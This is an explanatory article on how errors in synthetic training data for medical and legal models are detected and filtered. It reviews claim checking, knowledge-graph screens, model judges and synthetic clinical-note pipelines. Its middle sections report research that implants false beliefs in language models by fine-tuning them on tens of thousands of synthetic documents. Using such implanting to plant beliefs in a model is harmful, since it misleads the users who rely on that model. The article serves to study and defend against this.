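Alber and colleagues also built a defence, which checks a model's output against a knowledge graph. This is a database of relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The screen looks up the relationships stated in a passage and flags the passage if the graph doesn't support them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure is its recall, the share of real errors that a check catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. The paper's abstract gives instead an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the two, and the precision follows from it:

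precision = (F1 × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one alarm in five was therefore false. The proportion would be much higher where harmful passages are rare. For instance, if half of the test passages were harmful, the screen must also have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With those rates, it would raise about 24 false alarms for every real one if only 1% of passages were harmful.

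The team designed the screen to check a finished model's answers, but a developer could also run it on synthetic examples before training. It can check only the relationships in its graph, so it would flag a correct new treatment until someone updated the graph.

### False facts that persist

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model adopts a false fact after training on synthetic documents that all support it. They used a generator to write 40,000 documents for each of 24 false facts, imitating news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other types of text. They then mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on one fact at a time.

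One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing software for a smart oven, answering questions about safety rules in bakery kitchens, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the false facts, the model's work on such tasks was consistent with the false version. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, made only a slight difference. The model also kept to most of the false facts through four rounds of argument with another model.

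Models were less likely to reject false claims from their training data when the claims were plausible, such as a wrong technical detail about Roman concrete. By contrast, a model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausible falsehoods are a particular concern in medicine and law, where they make up most of the errors that survive a quick review.

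Training on varied documents also made the false fact spread further than training on paraphrases of one text. Builders ask for variety because it helps a model learn, but it also helps the model learn mistakes. A generator that turns one outdated legal guide into questions, client letters and case summaries comes close to the method Slocum and colleagues used on purpose.

But no one would write 40,000 documents about one wrong fact by accident, and fewer documents probably have a weaker effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same kind of training to implant false claims about the approval of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and about a Kansas vote on abortion. The false fact left a weaker trace in the model's internal activity when there were fewer documents or more unrelated text was mixed in. These changes also affected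 how closely the model's answers followed the false fact. Neither study establishes how few documents would be enough to implant a false fact.

A model can learn a false claim as true even when its training documents label the claim false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that described invented events and repeatedly warned that they had never happened. In one such event, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. *Negation Neglect* reports that in tests on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large recent model, the average share of answers treating such claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. When the same documents were in the prompt instead, the models treated the claims as false.

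Corrections that supplied the true fact worked better than warnings. But even when the documents named the real winner or made a similar correction, the average rate of belief in the false claims was still high, at 39.9%, according to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Journalists' fact-checks, leaflets about medical myths and retraction notices usually repeat the claim they refute. Anyone fine-tuning a model on these texts would do better to rewrite them as plain statements of what is true, at least until a test on the chosen model shows that the originals are safe.

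### When correct text makes a model less accurate

Newman and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* that human-written text from a reliable source is not always the better choice for training. They fine-tuned three small models to write about people, plots and medical terms, using either Wikipedia articles or text that the model itself had written. They split each model-written passage into atomic claims, removed some of them and had another model join the rest back together.

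The team chose which claims to keep in three ways. One version kept claims at random, another kept those that the Wikipedia article supported, according to a claim checker, and the third used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is supported. The team trained the probe on separate examples that the claim checker had labelled, so even this method needed some reference text.

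On medical terms, 34.6% of the claims written by untuned Mistral-7B had support in Wikipedia. The other results were:

| Training text for Mistral-7B | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 56.8% |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 41.1% |
| Model's own text, claims kept if Wikipedia supported them | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, claims kept by the probe | 68.8% |

Filtering the model's text by checking it against Wikipedia raised the share of supported claims by about 20 points over random filtering, and the probe added another 8. A builder without access to the model's internal activity can therefore get much of the benefit from an ordinary claim checker.

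The percentage gains look less impressive alongside the number of claims. Untuned Mistral-7B wrote about 66 claims per answer, of which roughly 23 had support. After training on Wikipedia text, it wrote about nine, of which roughly five had support. It made far fewer false statements but also left out most of the true ones. All of the fine-tuned models wrote much shorter answers because the team had limited the length of the training texts. The model trained on probe-filtered text also refused to answer 18% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. A short accurate answer may be better than a long unreliable one in a tool that defines medical terms, but the statements missing from a clinical summary could be the important ones.

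Newman and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia text did worse because it contained facts unfamiliar to the model. This hypothesis goes back to work by Gekhman and colleagues in 2024, who sorted facts by how reliably a model could already recall them. They found that fine-tuning on facts the model couldn't recall made it hallucinate more about other things. The usual explanation is that such examples teach the model to produce an answer whether or not it can recall one. Text the model wrote itself, by contrast, mostly contains facts it can recall.

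Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and then tested that explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, on 8,000 facts it consistently got right and 8,000 it always got wrong. Its accuracy on other facts it had gotten right before fine-tuning reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it already got right, accuracy stayed near 96%. All the facts were true, so false training data did not cause the drop.

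The team then invented place names and assigned each one to a country. Some names resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with city-like names, but by no more than 4 with random codes. Learning to answer without knowledge would not alone explain this difference, because both kinds of name should then have done equal damage. Nor would running out of storage space, since the model learned the same number of facts in both cases.

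Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may also place Milan there. In a simplified mathematical model of this process, the chance of forgetting an old fact increases with

learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared overlap ÷ dimension) ÷ margin

The learning rate sets how much each example changes the weights. Overlap measures how similar the new subjects are to the old one in the model's internal activity, and dimension is the number of values that represent each subject. Margin is the lead the correct answer had over its closest rival before fine-tuning. Doubling the typical overlap does as much damage here as quadrupling the number of new facts. The team presents this as a guide to which facts are at greater risk and doesn't claim it predicts exact rates.

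If the account is right, medicine could be a difficult case. Many drugs in the same class have similar names, such as metoprolol and atenolol, and adding facts about one could disturb facts about the other. Rarely mentioned drugs would probably be most at risk, since the model's answers about them already have small margins. This extrapolates from experiments on places and simple encyclopedia facts.

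The remedy is to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues first trained it briefly on familiar facts and kept a frozen copy. They then continued training on the full set, with a penalty whenever the model's predictions moved away from those of the copy:

total loss = error on the training examples + λ × difference from the copy's predictions

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, called self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. When the aim is only to teach a format, a simpler option is to update just the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and freeze the rest of the network. With this approach, the model learned the format and kept its old facts, but picked up only 1% of the new ones.

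Both remedies also worked on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public data set. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and results could differ in the much larger models that most people use.

Neither remedy checks whether a new fact is true. A model trained with self-distillation would still learn a wrong deadline for Florida, though it would keep its knowledge of other deadlines. Attention-only training should keep out both true and false new facts, although the team didn't test it on false ones.

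Using fewer examples may also help. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), the factual performance of five models peaked with 240 fine-tuning examples and often fell significantly with more. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how reliably the model could already reproduce the facts in them. The best number will vary with the task. A set of 240 is also small enough for an expert to read in full, which is an advantage whatever its effect on forgetting.

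### How many errors to accept

Scattered errors seem much less dangerous to a fine-tuned model than repeated ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that models trained on sets with 10% wrong answers gave no dangerous advice in law, health or finance, and Wang and colleagues saw no malicious answers at 5%. A builder whose checks leave 2% of the examples wrong therefore has little reason to expect a reckless or malicious model. But those tests didn't cover the facts that the training examples got wrong, and a model can do well on general questions while repeating a specific error.

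If 300 of the 6,000 examples in a set are wrong, the error rate is 5%, but the effect on the model can depend on whether the errors repeat. If the 300 mistakes are unrelated, each appears once per pass through the data, and the model's earlier training may outweigh many of them. If all 300 come from the same outdated page and give the old Florida deadline, the model could easily learn it. It makes sense to set an error limit for each important claim as well as for the whole set. The builder can count how many examples depend on each claim or source and check the most frequent ones first. Topics with few examples need separate attention because a handful of errors can make up most of the training data on them. Tests of the trained model should cover the same claims.

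The right filter depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. If a hospital wants a model to write discharge letters in its own format, familiar facts are enough, and the model's internal signals can help select them. The same filter could remove the examples a law firm needs to teach a model new law. A model trained on Florida law from before 2023 might well mark the new two-year deadline as unsupported and accept the old four-year one.

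## Checking claims against sources

A builder who wants to teach a model new law or new medicine can't select training text by what a model already knows. The alternative is to compare each claim with an outside source, which usually takes six steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim lost in the split.
3. Find an authoritative source for each claim and record the source's date.
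4. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Delete the faulty claims, repair them or pass them to a person.
6. Join the text again and check it as a whole.

### Splitting the text

Splitting an answer carelessly into claims can remove details needed to check them. For example, the answer "Someone hurt by a careless driver in Florida in May 2024 has two years to sue, because the legislature cut the old four-year limit in March 2023" might be reduced to the claim "The limit is two years", which is right for that crash but wrong for one in February 2023. The instructions for splitting clinical notes in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) guard against this by requiring each claim to make a single assertion, name its subject without a pronoun and include a date.

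Models seem to split short scientific sentences into claims fairly well. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors rated the quality of the results as high. In longer text, a model can drop a claim, so it goes unchecked. The method in *VeriFact* (2025) looks for parts of the original that no claim covers, then has a model confirm that the content is missing.

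The word "because" in the Florida answer is harder to handle, since it belongs to neither half of the sentence. Medical text has many such links. A potassium result means little without the normal range, and a recommendation may hold only for patients with a particular finding. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, grouped related clauses into "snippets" and checked each group as one unit. GPT-5.4 judged units from 276 answers to health questions, working from memory. Its F1 score for finding false units rose from 0.32 with atomic claims to 0.43 with snippets. Rewording single claims to restore their context gave nearly all of the gain for self-contained facts, but only about a quarter of it where clauses depended on one another.

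People had decided where those snippets began and ended. When a model instead split the answers into claims and grouped the claims, GPT-5.4 did about as well as before, but four of the five other checkers did worse than with atomic claims. A builder with a small, cheap checker should probably reword atomic claims, and group claims only with a stronger checker.

### Choosing a source

For grounded text, the builder checks claims against the document that the generator worked from. For closed-book text, the builder has to choose between a fixed set of approved sources and a web search. With a fixed set, the builder can check the date and status of each source once. A web search covers more topics but will sometimes return pages that are outdated or written by a model.

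Search may help less than expected. Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for up to five rounds per unit. Its F1 score on the test set was 0.50, compared with 0.49 without search. The score reached 0.55 only when the team left out the 39% of units on which the checker was unsure. Leaving them out is still useful if a person can examine those units.

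A source also has to address the claim closely. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained one error. DeepSeek-R1 correctly located 76% of the errors without any sources. It located 77% when given three related texts from the collection the test texts came from, but only 71% when given journal articles and clinical guidelines. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the related texts, because the search may often have found the original of the passage being tested.

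Structured databases allow exact comparison. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that compares statements in a hospital summary with the patient's record without using a language model. It relies on a similarity measure and on rules for numbers, time and negation. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, it had an F1 score of 0.86. A person can trace how such a checker reached its verdict, and the same input always gets the same verdict. But like the knowledge-graph screen for medical misinformation, it can't confirm a correct claim that is missing from its database. Free-text sources are better for checking statements with conditions, such as "unless the patient has kidney disease".

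A claim about a patient may need to be checked against both a medical reference and the patient's record. In the *MedSNIP* data, 4.9% of snippets were labeled one way as general medicine and the opposite way for the specific patient. For example, co-trimoxazole is a standard treatment for some infections but a poor choice for someone on warfarin, and a checker with only a textbook would approve it for that patient.

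Cost limits how much checking is practical. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) counts five operations for each claim in a common search-based method, and long answers can contain hundreds of claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on a medical model whose developers check claims during training, describes a system that saves money by storing each verdict and reusing it when the same claim, or one with a similar meaning, comes up again. Reusing verdicts for similar claims is risky in these fields because a similarity search can match "5 mg" with "50 mg". A builder could require numbers, names, dates and negations to match exactly before reusing a verdict.

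### Reaching a verdict

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The checker may use only the reference summary, so a plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention counts as not addressed. The label also depends on how certain the claim is. If the summary raises pneumonia as a possibility and the claim states it as a diagnosis, the claim is contradicted. This rule catches the common paraphrasing error of changing "may reduce" to "reduces".

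An entailment model or a model judge can assign the labels. An entailment model is usually a small model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. It is cheaper to run on millions of claims than a model judge, but a judge works from written instructions and is easier to adapt. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) combines the two by training three small medical models on verdicts from GPT-4.1 and pooling their predictions. The small models will also have learned some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

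Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, present a system called CHECK that asks two separate questions about each statement. The first is whether the database supports it, and the second is whether the database contradicts it. The answers give four possible verdicts:

| Database supports it | Database contradicts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact |
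| No | Yes | Hallucination |
| Yes | Yes | Judgement error, possibly because the database conflicts with itself |
| No | No | Coverage gap |

According to the paper's abstract, CHECK cut hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%, but the drop came from changing what the answering model was given to read. Llama 3.3 70B answered 1,500 questions about clinical trials. When it was given only a trial's title, 31% of its answers were hallucinations. The rate fell to 3.6% with the full trial record and 0.3% with a curated summary. The result is good evidence for grounded generation, but it doesn't measure how well CHECK filters errors. The same model also judged the answers, so it could have missed its own mistakes.

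The coverage gaps are more informative for someone building a filter. They made up 29% of answers written from the title and 16% of those written from the full record. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think many of the gaps in the first group were false answers, while those in the second were more often true facts missing from the database. If they are right, a "not found" result is stronger evidence of a false answer when the generator worked from the title than when it had the full record.

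In grounded generation, a builder can delete a claim that the source doesn't contain. In an invented patient case, only the medicine needs checking. For closed-book text, it makes sense to try a second source before dropping the claim or passing it to an expert. CHECK sends claims that its database doesn't cover to a second classifier, which measures how much several models' predictions vary when a question is reworded. Unstable answers are more likely to be false. An error that all the models learned from the same bad source will look stable, so CHECK flags an answer for human review when the database contradicts it but the classifier accepts it.

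### Repairing the text and checking it again

Deleting a faulty claim works well when the claim stands alone but can damage connected prose. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) points out that the loss of a caveat or counterevidence can make the remaining true facts misleading. A builder can instead have a model rewrite the faulty claim from the source passage. The rewrite is new model output, so it needs checking too.

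A text can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. "She developed a rash and started amoxicillin" contains the same two events as "She started amoxicillin and developed a rash", but only the second suggests an allergy. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, using a model to retell the same events in the wrong order. Checkers were compared by AUC, the chance that a checker scores an accurate text above a misleading one. FactScore, a well-known method that checks atomic claims one by one, had an AUC of 50%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini, which read the whole text, reached only 64%.

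A builder needn't depend on newer models doing better, though they may well do so. Zheng and colleagues improved on claim-by-claim methods by checking the order of events as well as the facts. For a clinical note, a builder could check the order using the dates attached to the claims when the note was split.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a data set contains 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones:

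false claims left = 500 × 0.10 = 50

true claims left = 9,500 × 0.90 = 8,550

error rate after filtering = 50 ÷ 8,600 ≈ 0.58%

The error rate falls from 5% to 0.58%, but the filter discards 950 true claims along with the 450 false ones. An expert could recover the true claims by reading the 1,400 rejected ones, which is far less work than reading all 10,000. Running the same checker again would help much less, because most of the 50 remaining errors are probably the kind it tends to accept.

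The filter rejects 14% of all claims. If a builder discarded every document containing a rejected claim, only 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, of documents with 20 claims each would remain, assuming independent verdicts. Builders who work with long documents therefore have little choice but to delete or repair individual claims.

The lost true claims may also be the ones the data set most needs. A checker that rejects any claim it can't find in its sources will reject a larger share of true claims about rare diseases, because fewer sources mention them. In an invented example, 500 of the 9,500 true claims concern rare diseases, and the checker rejects 300 of those and 650 of the others. It still rejects 10% of true claims overall, but it rejects 60% of those about rare diseases. None of the studies here measured this effect. A builder can measure it by comparing rejection rates across topics, and can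 then send rejected claims on rare topics to an expert first.

### Why most alarms can be false

A checker that looks accurate in testing can produce mostly false alarms in use. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied peer reviews, in which researchers assess one another's papers, and counted a statement as a hallucination if the paper under review didn't support it. One reviewer, for example, asked why the paper used a threshold of 0.5 when the paper gave 0.2.

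Researchers trained a checker, a version of Qwen3-32B, on reviews with planted errors. It did well on a separate set in which about half of the reviews had planted errors, and 87% of its alarms were correct. The researchers then ran it on 1,161 real reviews. Two experts had already read these without seeing the checker's output and found genuine errors in 20. The checker flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews without errors, a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Only about 7% of its 272 alarms were correct.

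The general formula is:

precision = (recall × share with errors) ÷ (recall × share with errors + false-alarm rate × share without errors)

Here recall was 100%, the false-alarm rate was 22.1%, and 1.7% of the reviews had errors, so precision was 0.017 ÷ (0.017 + 0.221 × 0.983) ≈ 7%. The published scores imply a lower false-alarm rate on the planted test, about 13%. Even at that rate, only about one alarm in ten would have been real, so precision was low mainly because so few reviews had errors.

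These counts are for whole reviews, each containing many claims. The false-alarm rate per claim must therefore have been much lower than 22%, so that figure can't be used in the calculation for 10,000 claims above. The experts may also have missed some errors, in which case a few of the alarms counted as false were correct. But the result was similar in a separate check, where the experts examined 200 alarms from a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11. Some of the other alarms arose because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper itself.

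A checker can raise few false alarms even when errors are rare. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training for the task, flagged 17 of the 20 reviews with errors and only three of those without, a precision of 85%. It missed three errors that the trained checker caught. Which checker is better depends on who reads the alarms. A dataset builder with an expert available might accept the trained checker's 272 alarms to find all 20 errors, but an automatic filter that deleted every review it flagged would discard more than a fifth of the good ones.

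Medical checkers can be much more prone to false alarms. In *MedFact*, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91% of the faulty texts, but its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. *MedFact* calls this "over-criticism". When several copies of the model debated each text, they flagged 96% of the faulty texts and about 84% of the correct ones. Giving the model three related texts from the same collection lowered these rates to 87% and about 49%.

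The F1 scores make this performance look better than it is. Half the texts were faulty, so a program that flagged every text would score 0.67. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.68 and the human experts 0.75. The test overstates the problem in ordinary text because the team removed every item that all seven of its screening models classified correctly. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a builder would benefit from running any new checker on a few hundred passages known to be correct and counting how many it flags.

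### How far to trust a model judge

A checker and a generator that learned from the same web pages can share errors. If both learned the old Florida deadline, the checker may accept it even when given the new statute. The instruction to judge only by the reference is meant to prevent this, and a builder can test whether it works by planting claims that are widely believed but contradict the supplied source. Using a model from another developer helps only if the two models learned different things.

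Judges may also favour their own writing. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right, and that early studies often failed to separate this from bias. Later studies used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. But judges tend to mark answers less accurately when they are bad at the task themselves, and those studies didn't separate such mistakes from bias.

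A model's preference for its own writing probably matters less when it checks claims than when it chooses between whole documents. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) finds the preference clearest in earlier work where models scored free-form text. It was weak or absent in the paper's own tests, where a program could verify the answer. Checking whether a passage supports a claim falls somewhere between these two tasks. When a model compares documents, their order and length can also sway the result, according to research reviewed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Showing the model each pair in both orders reduces the effect of order.

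Judges can also disagree about the same text. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label answers to mental health questions, for example by whether the answer advised seeing a doctor. The judges' average Cohen's kappa was 0.118, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Two judges gave the same label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer suggested tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0 because both nearly always chose "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions. In one comparison, two judges' labels led to opposite, statistically significant conclusions about the same set of answers.

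Those judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the kappa scores didn't cover hallucinations. Stronger judges can do far better on a narrower question. In *MedFact*, five large models had kappa scores of 0.80 to 0.87 with medical professionals when judging whether another model had correctly located an error. On professional work more broadly, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites an OpenAI finding that its automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. A builder can therefore use a model judge for narrow questions when it has a source to check against, after comparing its verdicts with an expert's on a sample. Disagreement between two different judges is a good reason to send a claim to the expert.

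### Errors that source checking misses

The note that prescribed co-trimoxazole to a patient on warfarin would pass every check described so far, because its fault was an omission. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) observes that most methods for checking long texts measure how many of the claims are true, and that fewer measure whether the text includes the facts that a complete answer needs. To find omissions, a builder has to list the essential facts in the source and look for each one in the text. Someone has to decide which facts are essential. No source for the note mentioned the interaction, so in this case the list would have to come from a prescribing guideline.

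Emphasis is harder to check because there is no list of missing items. A news summary might give a drug's benefits in the first sentence and the deaths it caused in the last, or leave the deaths for the full article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) collects news previews that mislead by leaving out information, using the full article as the standard. A builder could adapt the test in *The Deliberative Illusion*, where a judge sees all the facts from an article and a selection of them, then decides whether the selection would seriously mislead readers about the event. This test depends on a judge's opinion, so it has the weaknesses described above. It also can't detect anything the original reporter left out.

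To catch errors copied from a source, the builder has to check the source's date and author, whether it has been retracted or replaced, and, for a court ruling, whether it appears in a legal database. This takes little work when many examples depend on each source. If a builder makes 40 examples from each of 250 documents, checking each document once takes 250 look-ups, whereas checking the source separately for every example would take 10,000. With one look-up, the builder would find that the *Lancet* study of hydroxychloroquine was retracted, even if all 40 examples reported it accurately.

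## Medical data: notes, case descriptions and question sets

Checking an example against sources is harder when the patient is invented. The patient's age and symptoms can be fictional, but the medical content has to be right. The other requirements for accuracy depend on whether the example is a clinical note, a case description or a question with its answer.

Many dataset builders give the generator little source material. Rao and colleagues reviewed 59 biomedical studies and found that only seven retrieved outside text, such as guidelines, for the generator to use.

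### Clinical notes

A synthetic note has to be medically possible, and it has to agree with the patient's other notes. If the patient has an operation on Thursday, Tuesday's note can't describe them recovering from it. Keeping a single note consistent is fairly easy, but a hospital stay can produce dozens, and it is harder to make them all agree.

Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, describe how a team at NHS England, which runs England's public health service, wrote 20 to 50 notes for each of 70 invented patients. The team used GPT-4o as the generator and no real patient data. The pipeline has five stages:

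1. **Patient.** A simulation program called Synthea supplies basic details such as age and gender, and GPT-4o adds others, such as a next of kin.
2. **Admission.** The pipeline draws a reason for admission from a hand-picked list for the patient's sex and age group. GPT-4o adds the ward, current medicines and medical history, then estimates the length of stay.
3. **Journey.** GPT-4o writes a bare timeline of events up to discharge. A validator, which is a model prompted to judge and correct another model's output, rewrites any unrealistic parts. GPT-4o then adds staff, details and decisions to each event.
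4. **Notes.** GPT-4o writes one note for each event, using the patient's details and the events so far. Another validator compares the note with both and corrects it.
5. **Finishing.** The pipeline adds abbreviations, typing errors and staff sign-offs.

Each note is checked against a journey that GPT-4o invented, so the note validator would not catch a wrong antibiotic that came from the journey. The only automatic check on the medical content is the validator that assesses whether the journey is realistic, and the paper doesn't mention giving it any reference text.

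Two notes can also contradict each other without either one contradicting the journey. The note validator receives the patient's details and the journey, but not the earlier notes. If the journey doesn't mention smoking, Monday's note could record that the patient smokes 20 cigarettes a day and Tuesday's that he has never smoked. A builder could prevent this by adding each accepted detail to the patient's record before generating the next note.

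The typing errors are a risk because a program adds them after the last validator has run. The program can swap neighbouring characters, which could turn 12.5 mg into 1.25 mg. The paper describes no protection for numbers. It would be safer to exempt doses, test results and drug names, or to check them again at the end.

The team's test of time order compares only the timestamps of events, so a note with the right date would pass even if it described events in the wrong order. The paper also describes readability measures and the use of models to judge fluency, relevance and agreement with the journey, but reports no scores from either. Its best evidence is the list of faults that reviewers found and the team then fixed. For example, GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, so the team began assigning allergies at their national rates. Clinicians also noticed that notes did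 not record that doctors had ruled out "red flag" symptoms, which are signs of a dangerous condition. The 70 released patients come from the improved pipeline, but no clinician reviewed that set before its release.

One missing feature is an option for complicated hospital stays, in which the first diagnosis turns out to be wrong or the patient catches an infection. A model trained on the existing journeys might learn that the first diagnosis is usually right. Poulett and colleagues also warn that the notes may under-represent rare cases and some groups of patients.

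They argue that some invented detail is acceptable. A note is longer than the event summary it is based on, so the generator has to add something, and they accept additions that are clinically realistic and consistent with the event. They also suggest that some hallucinations could add useful real-world noise. This is reasonable for testing software, the main purpose of the data set. It is riskier for training, because a detail can be consistent with the event and still be bad medicine. For example, a note that gives the wrong antibiotic or dose is still consistent with a summary that says "started antibiotics".

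Whether an invented detail is an error also depends on what the example is meant to teach. "No chest pain" is harmless in a note about a fictional patient if nothing else in the record conflicts with it. But if the example pairs a consultation with its summary, and nobody in the consultation mentioned chest pain, the same phrase in the summary teaches the model to make up findings.

### How often notes contain errors

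Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured errors of this kind in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, mostly with GPT-4 writing notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major when it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

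| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major ones still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. On average, every five notes contained about one major hallucination and three major omissions. A dataset builder who checks only for false statements would miss most of the major errors.

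Fabricated facts made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations of clinically relevant facts. Asgari and colleagues found the negations most worrying because they mostly appeared in the treatment plan and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated.

The team then graded the risk from major errors by combining how likely an error was with how much harm it could do, a method borrowed from medical device safety. On their scale of harm, an error that could kill one patient is "major" and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". By that logic, an error in training data may deserve a higher grade than the same error in one patient's note, because the trained model could repeat it to many people.

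Changes to the prompt greatly affected the number of errors. One revision added a request for important negative findings and an option to mark a problem's status as "unknown". Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one. In another version, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and wrote the note from that list. Compared with the same starting prompt, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Splitting text into single facts may still be a good way to check a note.

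These counts are small, and the team kept adjusting its prompts on the same few consultations, so the best results may not carry over to new ones. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts. The study still offers a useful comparison with clinicians, whose notes from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

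The rates cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, range from 1.47% to 61.6%, partly because the studies differ in their tasks and ways of counting. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23–25% in summaries of reports on a procedure that removes clots from the brain's arteries. Errors about the side of the affected vessel accounted for 45% of those hallucinations. Confusing left with right changes only one word, but a program can easily check that word against the report.

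### Case descriptions

A case description is a short account of one patient, usually written for teaching or testing diagnosis. The patient's symptoms, test results and course of illness have to fit together and lead to the stated diagnosis. If the description comes with a question, the details also have to rule out the other answers. A generator given only a diagnosis tends to describe an average patient, with the usual symptoms but no clear account of how one problem led to another.

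Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, tried to fix this for post-traumatic stress disorder. They used an established theory that divides the disorder into five components, including memories of the trauma and a sense of current threat. For each invented patient, they chose which components were present and which influenced which. The generator wrote the case from this plan, and a validator checked the text for each planned link. If one was missing, the generator added a sentence instead of rewriting the whole case.

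A model judge that hadn't seen the plans then read 110 cases of each type and looked for all 20 possible links between components. In cases written from a plan, it reported 75% of the planned links and 35% of the others. In cases written from demographic details alone, it reported about 30% of links whether or not they were in the patient's plan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the match between text and plan was 0.01 with demographic details alone and 0.41 with the plan. Extra detail without the links barely helped, as giving the generator typical statements from the patient but no plan raised the match only to 0.03.

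The plan also specified how strong each link should be, but the cases barely reflected this. The judge found the weakest links slightly more often than the strongest. A larger problem is that the team drew the links at random, so a case can match its plan perfectly and still describe a patient no clinician would ever meet. An expert therefore needs to approve the plans as well as the text. The same approach might work for a physical illness, with links such as missed tablets causing fluid build-up, which then causes breathlessness, but the study didn't test one.

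### Questions and answers

A model trained on a question set learns the answers, so each answer has to be correct for the date and the patient. If a question is about a supplied note, the note has to contain the answer, or the expected answer has to be that the information isn't in the note.

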